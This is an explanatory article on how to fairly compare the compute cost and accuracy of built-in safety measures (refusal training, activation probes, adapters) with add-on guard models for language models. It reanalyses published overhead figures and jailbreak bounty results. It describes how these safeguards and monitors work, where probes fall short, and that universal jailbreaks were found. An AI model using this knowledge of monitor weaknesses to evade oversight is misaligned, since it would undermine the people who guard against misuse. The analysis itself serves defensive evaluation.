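# Comparing the cost of built-in and add-on AI safety systems: how to design a fair test

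## What are native safety and overlay safety, and what is claimed for each?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to stop them from helping with serious harm, such as by explaining how to make a nerve agent or writing malware. *Native safety* is built into the weights of the model that answers users (the *base model*), or reads that model's internal signals during the same computation that produces the answer. An *overlay* is a separate system that checks the base model's prompts, responses or both. Many products combine the two.

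Overlays use extra computing power on every request they check. Several developers and sellers of native systems say that theirs do the same job with a small fraction of that extra computing power and no loss of accuracy. Testing such a claim requires some knowledge of how a language model uses computing power and how researchers count a detector's mistakes.

### How a language model spends compute

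A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, it runs a *forward pass*, which sends the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below to compute a new list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

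Putting the whole text through the network again for each new token would repeat most of the work, so serving software caches some intermediate results for every token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that inference (running a trained model) then has two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In *decode*, it produces the answer token by token. The phases strain different parts of the hardware. On Google's TPU v5e chip, a prompt of more than about 240 tokens supplies enough arithmetic to keep the processing units busy. Decoding for a single user leaves them mostly idle, because the chip has to fetch all the model's weights from memory to produce each token. It takes around 240 simultaneous requests to keep them busy during decode. The same added operation can therefore slow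 the system very little or quite a lot, depending on which resource is short at that moment.

People still count operations for a first estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual rule that a model with N parameters performs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The rule holds for a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, N should count only those used. So a dense model with 27 billion parameters performs about 54 billion operations per token, and one with 4 billion performs about 8 billion.

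The full formula has a second term, 2 × layers × context length × width, for the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. Width is how many numbers the model holds per token at each layer. With the standard proportions that Kaplan and colleagues assume, N is about 12 × layers × width², so the ratio of the second term to the first is the context length divided by 12 times the width. In a model 4,096 numbers wide, the two terms are equal at about 49,000 tokens. The second term is therefore negligible for short chats but not for long documents. In a small, narrow model, the terms become equal at a shorter context length than in a large one, which matters when a small model has to check a large model's long conversations.

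### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a standalone guardrail, reports these counts for 607 test cases:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 363 | 6 | 369 |
| Harmless | 1 | 237 | 238 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the system catches, here 363 of 369, or 98.4%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1 of 238, or 0.4%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 363 of 364, or 99.7%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P+R), here 99.05%.

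Recall uses only the harmful cases in the table, and the false positive rate uses only the harmless ones. Precision uses both, so precision and F1 depend on the share of harmful cases, which is 61% here, far higher than in ordinary traffic. The false positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 238 harmless cases, and the paper's 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 2.34%.

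Most detectors output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system acts. That choice is the *operating point*. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless text. Some papers instead report the *AUC*, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

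### The range of designs

In **refusal training**, developers fine-tune the base model on examples and feedback until it refuses harmful requests by itself. This adds compute during training but none when the model is served. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from Apple, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that safety becomes entangled with everything else the model does. Fixing a newly found weakness means retraining and redeploying the whole model, and the training can lower performance on unrelated tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Refusal training also doesn't hold up well against determined attackers, which is the reason Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for adding a monitor to Google's models.

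**Instructions in the prompt.** An operator can write rules at the top of every conversation. By the 2N rule, processing 500 tokens of instructions takes a 27-billion-parameter base model 27 trillion operations, unless the server caches the result and reuses it across requests. Even with caching, the model still has to attend to those 500 tokens when it processes each later one. Instructions don't fit either definition neatly, because they work through the base model's own computation but are part of its input, where any customer can add them.

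In one variant, the base model itself judges the conversation. Krishna and colleagues appended a judging question after the user's prompt or the model's answer and reused the cache, so the only extra compute was for processing the question and generating the verdict. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a test set of harmful and harmless answers, this gave an AUC of 0.57, barely above chance. A simple classifier trained on the same model's activations reached 0.90, so the network contained information that the judging question did not draw out.

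A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the base model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Nearly all of its compute goes into that sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, calculates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, assumed to have 46 layers of width 4,096, needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 21,000 times as many.

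Krishna and colleagues attach larger trainable modules, called adapters, that run beside the base model and leave its weights unchanged. In their most elaborate version, a shrunken copy of the base model runs in parallel and receives the base model's activations at every layer, which adds less than 1% to the FLOPs. An adapter can also steer the answer by computing its own next-token scores, which the system blends with the base model's scores. The operator sets the proportion, or a classifier turns on the blending only for suspicious prompts.

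A **guard model** is a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and it is the most common form of overlay. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern, in which the guard receives the text and a list of hazard categories, then returns a verdict and the categories violated. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guards of this family at 1 to 9 billion parameters, but *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests guards from 86 million to 7 billion. A guard needs its own memory and its own forward pass over the prompt, the response or both. A guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict also needs compute to decode that text.

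*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards) by whether they act before, during or after the base model runs. A guardrail's position affects delay more than compute. In a comparison produced with the chipmaker Nvidia, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis notes that a check on the prompt can often run alongside the main request, whereas a check on the output may force the operator to delay showing text to the user.

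A *cascade* runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share p of requests reaches the second, the average cost per request is c₁ + p·c₂. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much per request as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second check on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that cost, which matches the share they report. When little traffic reaches the second stage, most of the cost comes from the first, so a nearly free probe is attractive there.

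Their later system works this way, with a probe that escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so their probe decides the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, and a language model decides only those in between. Cascades like these are both native and overlay safety. Harmful text that the first stage lets through never reaches the second, so improving the second stage cannot help catch it.

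### What "native" can mean

"Native" can mean trained into the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, describes native guardrails on its security blog as those that arise during pre-training and fine-tuning.

*PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, uses "native" for any guardrail that draws on signals from the protected model, in contrast to external guardrails, which run a separate model. The team freezes the base model and trains only an added module that reads its activations. In the paper's title, the team calls the system both "native" and "plug-in", which is consistent with this definition. However, the base model itself is no safer, since it behaves exactly as before without the module.

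Commercial usage is looser still. Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps*, from a security vendor, counts any guardrails that come with a model or platform as native, and names Amazon Bedrock among the providers. But AWS advertises the same guardrail service as an extra layer "beyond what's natively available", one that can also check models from OpenAI and Google. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* uses "built-in" for filters that stand between the user and the model on three cloud platforms. In *Native vs. Bolt-On*, Chitipotu, a vice president of the software company Sage IT, promotes "native" guardrails that are input and output guards on the company's own platform, which makes them overlays by the definitions used here.

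These senses of "native" differ in their implications for cost. Trained-in refusal adds no safety computation to a request, and a component that reads the model's activations adds a little. "Native to our platform" doesn't indicate how much computation is added, because the filter may well be a separate model running on the vendor's servers. A claim that native safety is cheaper is therefore unclear unless the claimant specifies which sense they mean.

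### The efficiency claim

The general claim is that native safety adds much less *inference overhead* than an overlay, at equal or better accuracy. Inference overhead is the extra compute, time or money as a share of what it takes to serve the base model alone. Kramár and colleagues make a strong version of the claim, reporting that probes perform better than language models "at over 10,000× lower cost". Chitipotu promises that native safety "will outperform bolt-on filtering", but concedes that it adds processing overhead.

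The gap is easy to reproduce by calculation. The table applies the 2N rule to a 27-billion-parameter base model. The probe's compute and the 5.5% escalation rate come from Cunningham and colleagues, and a guard is assumed to process each token once.

| Added system | Extra operations per token | Share of the base model's 54 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | none | 0% |
| Linear probe on all layers | 377 thousand | 0.0007% |
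| Probe, then a 4-billion guard on 5.5% of traffic | 0.44 billion | 0.8% |
| 4-billion guard on all traffic | 8 billion | 15% |
| 27-billion guard on all traffic | 54 billion | 100% |

These numbers make sense because the base model already has to compute a detailed representation of what a request is about in order to answer it. A guard model starts from the raw text and must compute such a representation again, usually with a smaller and weaker network. A probe reuses the base model's representation and only has to compute the last step.

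*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) states that the saving exists only if the text has already passed through the monitored model and the software has kept the activations. Text from anywhere else requires a full pass. The paper also states that its near-zero figure covers only the readout. It did not measure the overhead of intercepting, storing or moving the activations, so the figure is a lower bound.

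Equal accuracy is the less certain half of the claim. A guard model's developers can adjust every layer for spotting harm, whereas a probe must use activations that the base model computes for another purpose. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Krishna and colleagues compared their adapters with two separate guards, one as large as the base model and one about as small as the adapter. With Qwen2.5-7B, on detecting unsafe prompts, the best adapter had an AUC of 0.93, and the 7-billion-parameter guard and a 25-million-parameter guard both had 0.90. Since the tiny guard did as well as the large one on this task, a native design could save rather little compute. On detecting invented content in summaries, the adapter and the large guard both reached 0.88 and the tiny guard only 0.61, so reusing the base model's work helped a great deal. With another base model, Gemma2-9B, the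 large guard scored 0.93 on that task, compared with 0.89 for the adapter and only 0.70 for a plain linear probe.

Cunningham and colleagues found something similar with real attacks. They set a probe and two guard models to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of ordinary user conversations, and ran them on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to extract weapons-related information. The probe beat the smaller guard and almost matched the larger. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, even though all three had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

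### The case for overlays

An overlay needs only text, so a customer can run a guard on the inputs and outputs of a closed model. The customer cannot attach a probe, because that requires access to the model's activations. The same guard can also cover several base models from different companies, while a probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on.

Operators can also change an overlay without touching the base model. When someone discovers a new attack, the operator can retrain the guard and swap it in, and two customers of the same model can enforce different rules. Krishna and colleagues, whose own product competes with separate guards, fully concede this advantage. Airia's *Model-Agnostic AI Security* (2026), from a company that sells an overlay platform, adds that a provider's update may alter a model's refusals without notice, and that outside controls stay in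 place when the customer changes models. However, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that gathering enough examples to train a traditional safety classifier can be slow and expensive, although the classifier is quick and cheap to run.

Enkrypt AI's *Building Safer Generative AI from the Inside Out* (2025) argues the opposite, that filters cannot make a badly trained model safe because attackers will find a way past them. The company also sells external guardrails, and the same article recommends using both. This is a fair objection to relying on an overlay alone, but it does not show that a well-trained model can go without one.

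Guard models built on general language models may also handle unfamiliar inputs better. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. New probe designs fixed much of that, but jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved. They regard language models as inherently more robust to such shifts, so their cascade sends uncertain cases to one.

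If a model with its own trained refusals also has a guard, an attack has to get past both, and the second barrier is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared how detectors ranked the exchanges in their set of attacks. The probe's rankings and a guard model's were less alike than those of two guard models, although all of them were trained on similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger guard stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than a pair of guards, which cost more to run. The researchers tuned the averaging weights on the test data, which somewhat inflates every pair's results, but equal weights did nearly as well. For an operator who already runs one guard model, the result favours adding a probe over adding a second guard.

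## How can the same saving be reported as 40-fold or as 26%?

Cunningham and colleagues started with a guard model that read every exchange and ended with a probe that passes only suspicious exchanges to a guard. They report that this change cut compute 40-fold. The same change lowers the bill for running the whole service by about 26%, if an earlier Anthropic estimate of what its guards cost still holds. The figures differ because the 40-fold cut applies only to the compute used for safety, and most of the bill is for producing answers.

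### Overhead and total cost

Let B be the number of operations, seconds or dollars needed to serve the base model alone, and let G be the amount the safety system adds, in the same unit. The inference overhead is h = G/B, and the operator's total is B + G.

Suppose a new design makes the safety system k times cheaper, so that G falls to G/k. The operator's total falls from B + G to B + G/k. Dividing the difference by the old total gives

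saving on the whole bill = h(1 − 1/k) / (1 + h).

This cannot exceed h/(1 + h), which is what the operator would save by switching the safety system off. With an overhead of 25%, the limit is 20%. Cutting that overhead 10-fold saves 18%, and cutting it 100-fold saves 19.8%. Once the cut is already large, a larger multiple therefore saves the operator little more.

Developers also differ in what they divide by. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, the figure is G/(B + G), and the overhead is 0.16/0.84, or about 19%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses G/B. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the security components added 88 milliseconds to a base time of 310, an overhead of 28.4%, or 22% of the total time. The 88 milliseconds include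 18 for computing metrics and keeping logs. Another team might well leave those out, which would reduce the overhead to 22.6%.

### The 2025 system and its 23.7%

Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes. Haiku is the smallest, Sonnet is in the middle and Opus is larger. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two guards they fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one to check prompts and one to check responses. They reported an inference overhead of 23.7%.

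The researchers estimated this from prices and did not measure compute. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 prompt tokens and 607 response tokens, and multiplied these averages by Anthropic's customer prices per token. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the average exchange cost 6.7 cents. The guards read all 19,930 tokens at Haiku's input price, which Anthropic had lowered to $0.80 per million, so they cost 1.6 cents. That is 23.8% of the cost of the exchange, close enough to the reported figure to suggest that the researchers used these prices.

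Haiku previously cost $1 and $5 per million tokens, as the blogger Simon Willison notes in *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*. At those prices, the same guards reading the same text would have had an overhead of 29.7%. The price cut therefore lowered the overhead by six percentage points without reducing the amount of computation.

The result also depends heavily on how long prompts are relative to responses. At these prices, the guards add 27% to the cost of a prompt token but only 5% to the cost of a response token, because the base model's output is expensive and a guard only reads it. Prompts in the sample were about 32 times as long as responses. A service with short prompts and long answers would have had a much lower overhead.

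The 2025 paper's robustness results also need care because they come from two systems. The one with the moderate 23.7% overhead stopped over 95% of a large set of automated attacks, whereas Claude's own training stopped 14%. The best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which people attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one strategy that extracts detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions). That prototype's guards were as large as the model they protected, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. According to Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 system, one participant found a universal jailbreak in a later public demonstration.

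### The four systems of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The *last generation* has separate guards for prompts and responses, like the 2025 system, but its response guard is a smaller model than Haiku. The *exchange classifier* is a single Haiku-sized guard that reads the response together with the prompt, because some harmful responses look harmless on their own. The *two-stage cascade* puts a smaller guard in front of an updated exchange classifier. The *production system* uses a probe as the first stage and combines the probe's score with the second-stage guard's score.

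| System | Base model | Relative safety compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

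A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The 40-fold figure compares the production system with the exchange classifier (150/3.5, or about 43). Compared with the last generation, the cut is about 29-fold (100/3.5). The first figure is larger because the exchange classifier cost 50% more than the last generation. Using it as the reference is defensible because it had fewer vulnerabilities than the last generation, which brings the comparison closer to equal robustness. The researchers also name their reference in the abstract. But for a customer who wants to know how much cheaper safety has become since the last generation, the relevant figure is 29-fold.

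These figures leave out the base model's cost, which we need to calculate the total. Suppose the 100 stands for the 23.7% overhead of 2025. The exchange classifier then adds 35.6% to the base model's cost, the cascade 6.6% and the production system 0.8%. If the base model's cost, B, is 1, the total falls from 1.356 with the exchange classifier to 1.008 with the production system, a saving of about 26%.

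| Production system compared with | Cut in safety compute | Cut in the whole bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 43-fold | 26% |
| Last generation | 29-fold | 18% |
| Two-stage cascade | 8-fold | 5% |

The assumption is not quite right, because the last generation's response guard is smaller than the 2025 system's, and both of the last generation's guards protected a newer Claude. We can check it against a summary for a general audience, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The summary puts the production system's overhead at roughly 1%, which is close to 0.8%. Working backwards from 1% instead gives an overhead of 43% for the exchange classifier and a saving of 29% on the whole bill. The two starting points give similar answers, although Anthropic's 1% is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Sonnet 4.5 that the production system protects.

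The vulnerability rates suggest that the savings did not make the system less safe, but they rest on small counts. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the last generation and one in 198,000 attempts on the production system. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement could be luck. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascade and the production system. The rates cover only the bounty programme. Expert testers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

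The refusal rate rose slightly in the last step, from 0.036% for the cascade to 0.050% for the production system, though the two figures cover different periods and the second comes from a month in which the system ran silently beside real traffic. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop, by comparison with the 2025 figure of 0.38%. That earlier figure was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. Compared with the 0.073% of the last generation in the table, the drop is 32%, so the reported change depends on the reference, as it does for compute.

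### How much of the gain comes from the probe?

Part of the 43-fold cut did not come from probes. The cost fell 5.4-fold between the exchange classifier and the cascade, and Cunningham and colleagues attribute a 3-fold cut to the updated second-stage classifier alone. They built it from Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Haiku 3.5 and optimised the software that serves it. An operator who kept a pure overlay, with one guard reading everything, could have made the same 3-fold cut.

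This leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The cascade formula predicts a factor of 2.3, because the two stages together should cost 0.43 times as much as the second alone. Either the published factors are rough or the optimisations helped the first stage less than the second. Replacing the small first-stage guard with a probe then gave the remaining 8-fold cut.

Comparing the production system with the updated guard running on all traffic gives a fairer measure of what the probe contributes. That guard would come to about 50 on the table's scale, a third of 150, so the cut is about 14-fold. This is roughly what one would expect, because the probe uses almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the guard. If the escalated exchanges were of average length, that would give an 18-fold cut.

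If 100 stands for 23.7%, the newer guard cuts the total cost from 1.356 to 1.119, and the probe then cuts it to 1.008. About two-thirds of the money saved therefore comes from the newer guard, even though the probe has the larger multiple. But this split depends on the order of the changes. If Anthropic had added the probe first, while the guard was still expensive, the probe would have accounted for about 95% of the saving. The multiples don't depend on the order in this way, which is a good reason to report them, as long as the developer also reports the overhead before and after.

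The result shows that an overlay uses much less compute when a native component selects which exchanges it reads. It does not show that native safety beats an overlay, because the production system still contains a guard model, which accounts for nearly all of the system's remaining compute. In the final score for an escalated exchange, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the guard 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues did not run the same human testing on a probe without a guard, so the table has no row for native safety alone.

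### What the 100-fold figure refers to

The same paper also reports a 100-fold reduction, which is easy to mistake for a newer or more generous version of the 40-fold one. It comes from an offline experiment on exchanges that the researchers had collected from earlier human testing. They varied the threshold at which the probe passes an exchange to a guard built from Haiku 4.5, and compared each setting with running that guard on every exchange. At the best settings, the combination stopped more attacks than the guard alone, using about a hundredth of the compute.

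Nearly all the cost of such a combination comes from the guard, so a 100-fold cut means the guard reads only about 1% of the text. In production, the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to the guard, so the saving over the same reference can't be much more than 18-fold. The 100-fold figure is therefore what the design can achieve at a favourable threshold on one set of exchanges. The 40-fold figure is for the deployed threshold, but it includes the gain from replacing an older guard.

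### The same guard beside different base models

The four systems protected three different base models. Cunningham and colleagues do not believe that this substantially affects the comparison between the last generation and the exchange classifier, because the 2025 work showed that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The evidence for this is fairly good. On a sample of prompts from human testing, Sharma and colleagues found that refusal training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both guards lowered it to 0.5%.

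That answers a question about robustness, though. The base model matters whenever someone reports cost as an overhead, because the base model's cost is the denominator.

Under the 2N rule, a guard with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations for each token it reads. A dense base model with 9 billion parameters performs about 18 billion per token, so a guard that reads all the text once adds 89% to the compute. A dense model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token, so the same guard adds only 11%. If a native design then cuts the safety system's compute by a factor of 40, total compute falls by 46% for the small model and 10% for the large one.

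This gives both kinds of seller some room to choose a flattering example. A seller of native safety can compare its product with a large guard beside a small base model, and a seller of overlays can quote the overhead of a small guard beside a very large one. The overhead varies widely even within one family of models. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, puts guards of four sizes at 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% of the base model's compute.

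The 26% also depends on the size of the base model. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, but the 23.7% used in the calculation comes from a Sonnet model. Longterm Wiki's *Claude 3 Sonnet* lists Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens, five times the price of Sonnet. A guard that read every prompt at Haiku 3.5's price of $0.80 would add only about 5% to the cost of reading it with Opus 4. Cutting that guard's cost 43-fold would save the operator about 5% of the bill.

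List prices may be a poor guide to compute here. The same price-based calculation gives an overhead of about 0.1% for the production system on Opus 4 traffic, but Anthropic puts it at roughly 1%. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (Willison, 2025) notes that Haiku 4.5 costs more than Haiku 3.5, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens compared with $0.80 and $4. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report that the guard they built from Haiku 4.5 took a third as much compute to run. The relative compute figures of 2026 therefore seem to rest on a different measure from the price-based 23.7%, and the 26% depends on combining the two. To settle the size of the saving, Anthropic would have to publish figures for the guard and the base model in the same unit, for the same traffic.

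## What must be held equal between the two systems?

A matched baseline differs from the tested system only in the feature under test. Anthropic's successive systems differed in several ways at once, so the headline figures cannot show what the probe alone contributed.

Much of the evidence on matching comes from one family of guard models. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write about 260 tokens, mostly reasoning, before giving a verdict on each query. They released the models and a training set of about 127,000 examples, and other teams have since retrained the models, timed them again and tried to outperform them. Nearly all of these comparisons are between two add-on systems, but the same mistakes in matching would distort a comparison between an add-on and a built-in system. The GuardReasoner results show how large those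 mistakes can be.

### What goes wrong when a condition differs

Both systems must protect the same version of the same base model. A more cautious base model leaves fewer harmful answers for any safety system to stop. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) sent four commercial models requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with half of them and its o1 with fewer than 15%, although the two scored about the same on a test of chemistry knowledge. A built-in system on o1 would therefore look better than an add-on system on GPT-4o even if neither safety system did anything.

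The two systems also need the same policy, meaning the same list of harms and the same treatment of borderline cases. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored one guard, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with a strict and a loose reading of its labels. On harmful requests, its F1 was 76.55 with the strict reading and 83.71 with the loose one. On harmful responses the order reversed, with 81.10 for strict and 78.77 for loose. The guard did the same computation in each case. A native system trained on a benchmark's own policy can therefore score several points higher than a guard built for another policy without being any better at spotting harm.

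Training data can matter even more. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter design, each on a different public dataset. On ToxicChat, a test set of real user queries, the version trained on ToxicChat's own training examples had an F1 of 83.69. The other two had 70.38 and 69.25. If a developer trains a probe on a benchmark's examples and compares it with an off-the-shelf guard, a gap of 14 points may be due entirely to the training data.

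The two systems must have the same scope, which means they read the same text, read it at the same points and produce the same kind of output. A probe that scores only prompts does less work than a guard that reads prompts and responses, but it misses harmful answers to innocent-looking questions. Streaming, where users see the answer as the model writes it, can also change how much a guard reads. Suppose the operator wants a check after every 100 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. A guard that rereads the answer from the beginning at each check reads 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 tokens. A guard that caches its earlier work reads only 1,000. A guard that runs once at the end also reads 1,000, but the user has to wait until then to see the answer. The required output also affects relative speed. Islam and colleagues' guard was 133 times as fast as a reasoning guard when both gave a one-word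 verdict, and 19 times as fast when both also had to list the unsafe phrases.

Tuning effort must also be equal, but it is harder to check from outside. Liu and colleagues, who developed GuardReasoner, also trained a 1-billion-parameter guard to give labels without any reasoning. Its average F1 was 74.71, and training on the reasoning raised this to 81.01. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) then reported a score of 81.42 for a label-only guard trained on the same Llama model and nearly the same data. That is 6.71 points above the first label-only guard, about the same as the 6.30 points that reasoning appeared to add. Differences in scoring do not explain the gap between the two label-only guards, because the two papers' scores for the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner differ by only 0.3 points. The original results did contain a warning sign, as the label-only baseline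 got worse as the model grew, falling to 67.48 at 8 billion parameters.

Serving software can make the same model fast or slow. GuardReasoner's developers timed its 8-billion-parameter version at 35.77 milliseconds per query on one Nvidia H100 chip, using vLLM, a program that processes many requests together. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports 4,407.8 milliseconds on the same type of chip, 123 times as long. Both may be right, since the first figure looks like total time divided by the number of queries and the second like the wait for a single query. But if a built-in system were timed the first way and an add-on guard the second, the built-in system would appear about a hundred times faster because of the timing method alone. Hardware also affects timings. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) does not treat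 its timings on one H100 as comparable with Nvidia's, which came from eight older A100 chips.

Finally, guards improve from year to year, so a native system from 2026 should be compared with a guard from about the same date. In the *REALGUARD* tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard from 2024, scored an F1 of 68.80 on harmful requests. The smallest Qwen3Guard, a 0.6-billion-parameter guard from 2025, scored 73.99 or 80.69, depending on how its labels are read. By the 2N rule, it performs about a thirteenth as many operations per token as Llama Guard 3, but it took slightly longer per query (33 milliseconds compared with 29) because it generates more tokens.

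### Four arms on one base model

Even a well-matched pair of systems leaves open how much harm there was to prevent and whether the two would work better together. A full comparison has four arms:

| | No overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| **Without native safety** | Base model alone | Overlay only |
| **With native safety** | Native only | Both |

A buyer choosing between the two kinds of system needs to compare the "overlay only" and "native only" arms. Testing the base model alone shows how much harm each system removes, and testing both systems together shows whether adding a second is worth its cost. If the native system is a probe, the base model is the same model with the probe switched off. If it is refusal training, the base model is a version with the same general training but no refusal training, which usually only the developer has.

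In practice the "overlay only" arm is often missing, because most chat models already have refusal training. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, an Nvidia study, note that most applications need guardrails on top of it. The operator of such a system bears the burden of the refusal training, including any harm it does to the model's other abilities, as well as the guard's compute on every request. The guard adds protection only against what the training missed.

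Suppose that refusal training alone stops 80% of harmful requests, a guard alone stops 90%, and they miss requests independently. Together they stop 98%. For every 100 harmful requests, the guard prevents 90 harmful answers on an untrained model but only 18 on the trained one, using the same compute. A seller of built-in safety can exploit this by comparing its model with a safety-trained model plus a guard, which counts the cost of both the training and the guard against the add-on system. A seller of add-on safety can credit the guard with all 98%, even though training alone would stop 80%.

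Reporting results before and after mitigation prevents both tricks. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish what a model can do before any safeguards are added and how the finished system behaves. By their count in July 2025, OpenAI had published both results for o1, Anthropic only the pre-safeguard results for Claude 3.5, Google only the finished-system results for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek neither for R1. To compare costs, developers would also need to report a result after each safeguard. The 2025 tests by Sharma and colleagues come close to this, with one result after refusal training and another after adding guards. Comparing the two shows that the guards gave nearly all the protection.

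Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, ran all four arms on Mistral-7B with 50 prompts per test set, using safety instructions in the prompt in place of native safety. On requests for malware, the share of exchanges judged harmful was 48% for the base model alone, 50% with the full set of instructions, 44% with a filter and 40% with both. The margin of error is about 14 points either way, so these differences could all be chance. The study does report the filter's running time separately from the model's, at about 0.1 seconds for the filter and about 8 seconds for generating an answer.

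In Abdulkadir's study, the same classifier served as filter and judge, which seems to have spoiled the results on jailbreaks. In one setting it replaced every answer it scored as probably harmful with a refusal, yet it still judged 90% of the exchanges harmful, presumably because it was reacting to the prompts. A separate judge would have avoided this. The study's approach to tuning is more useful. Abdulkadir treated the choice of instructions and filter settings as a search over 48 combinations, and in 24 short trials an automatic search found settings about as good as the best. Giving each system the same number of trials is a simple way to match tuning effort.

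### Separating architecture from engineering

Developers tend to optimise the system they are proposing and leave the baseline unchanged. To avoid this bias, a two-by-two design tests the built-in and add-on systems before and after optimisation, and optimises both in the same way, for example with the same serving software and batching.

The timings by Islam and colleagues fill such a table, although both of their systems are overlays. One guard writes out its reasoning, while the other, LR-GUARD, is trained to do the corresponding work in 32 extra input positions, which it processes in a single pass. The optimisation is batching, or processing many inputs together.

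| Time per input | One at a time | In batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 9,821 ms | 664 ms |
| LR-GUARD | 505 ms | 61 ms |

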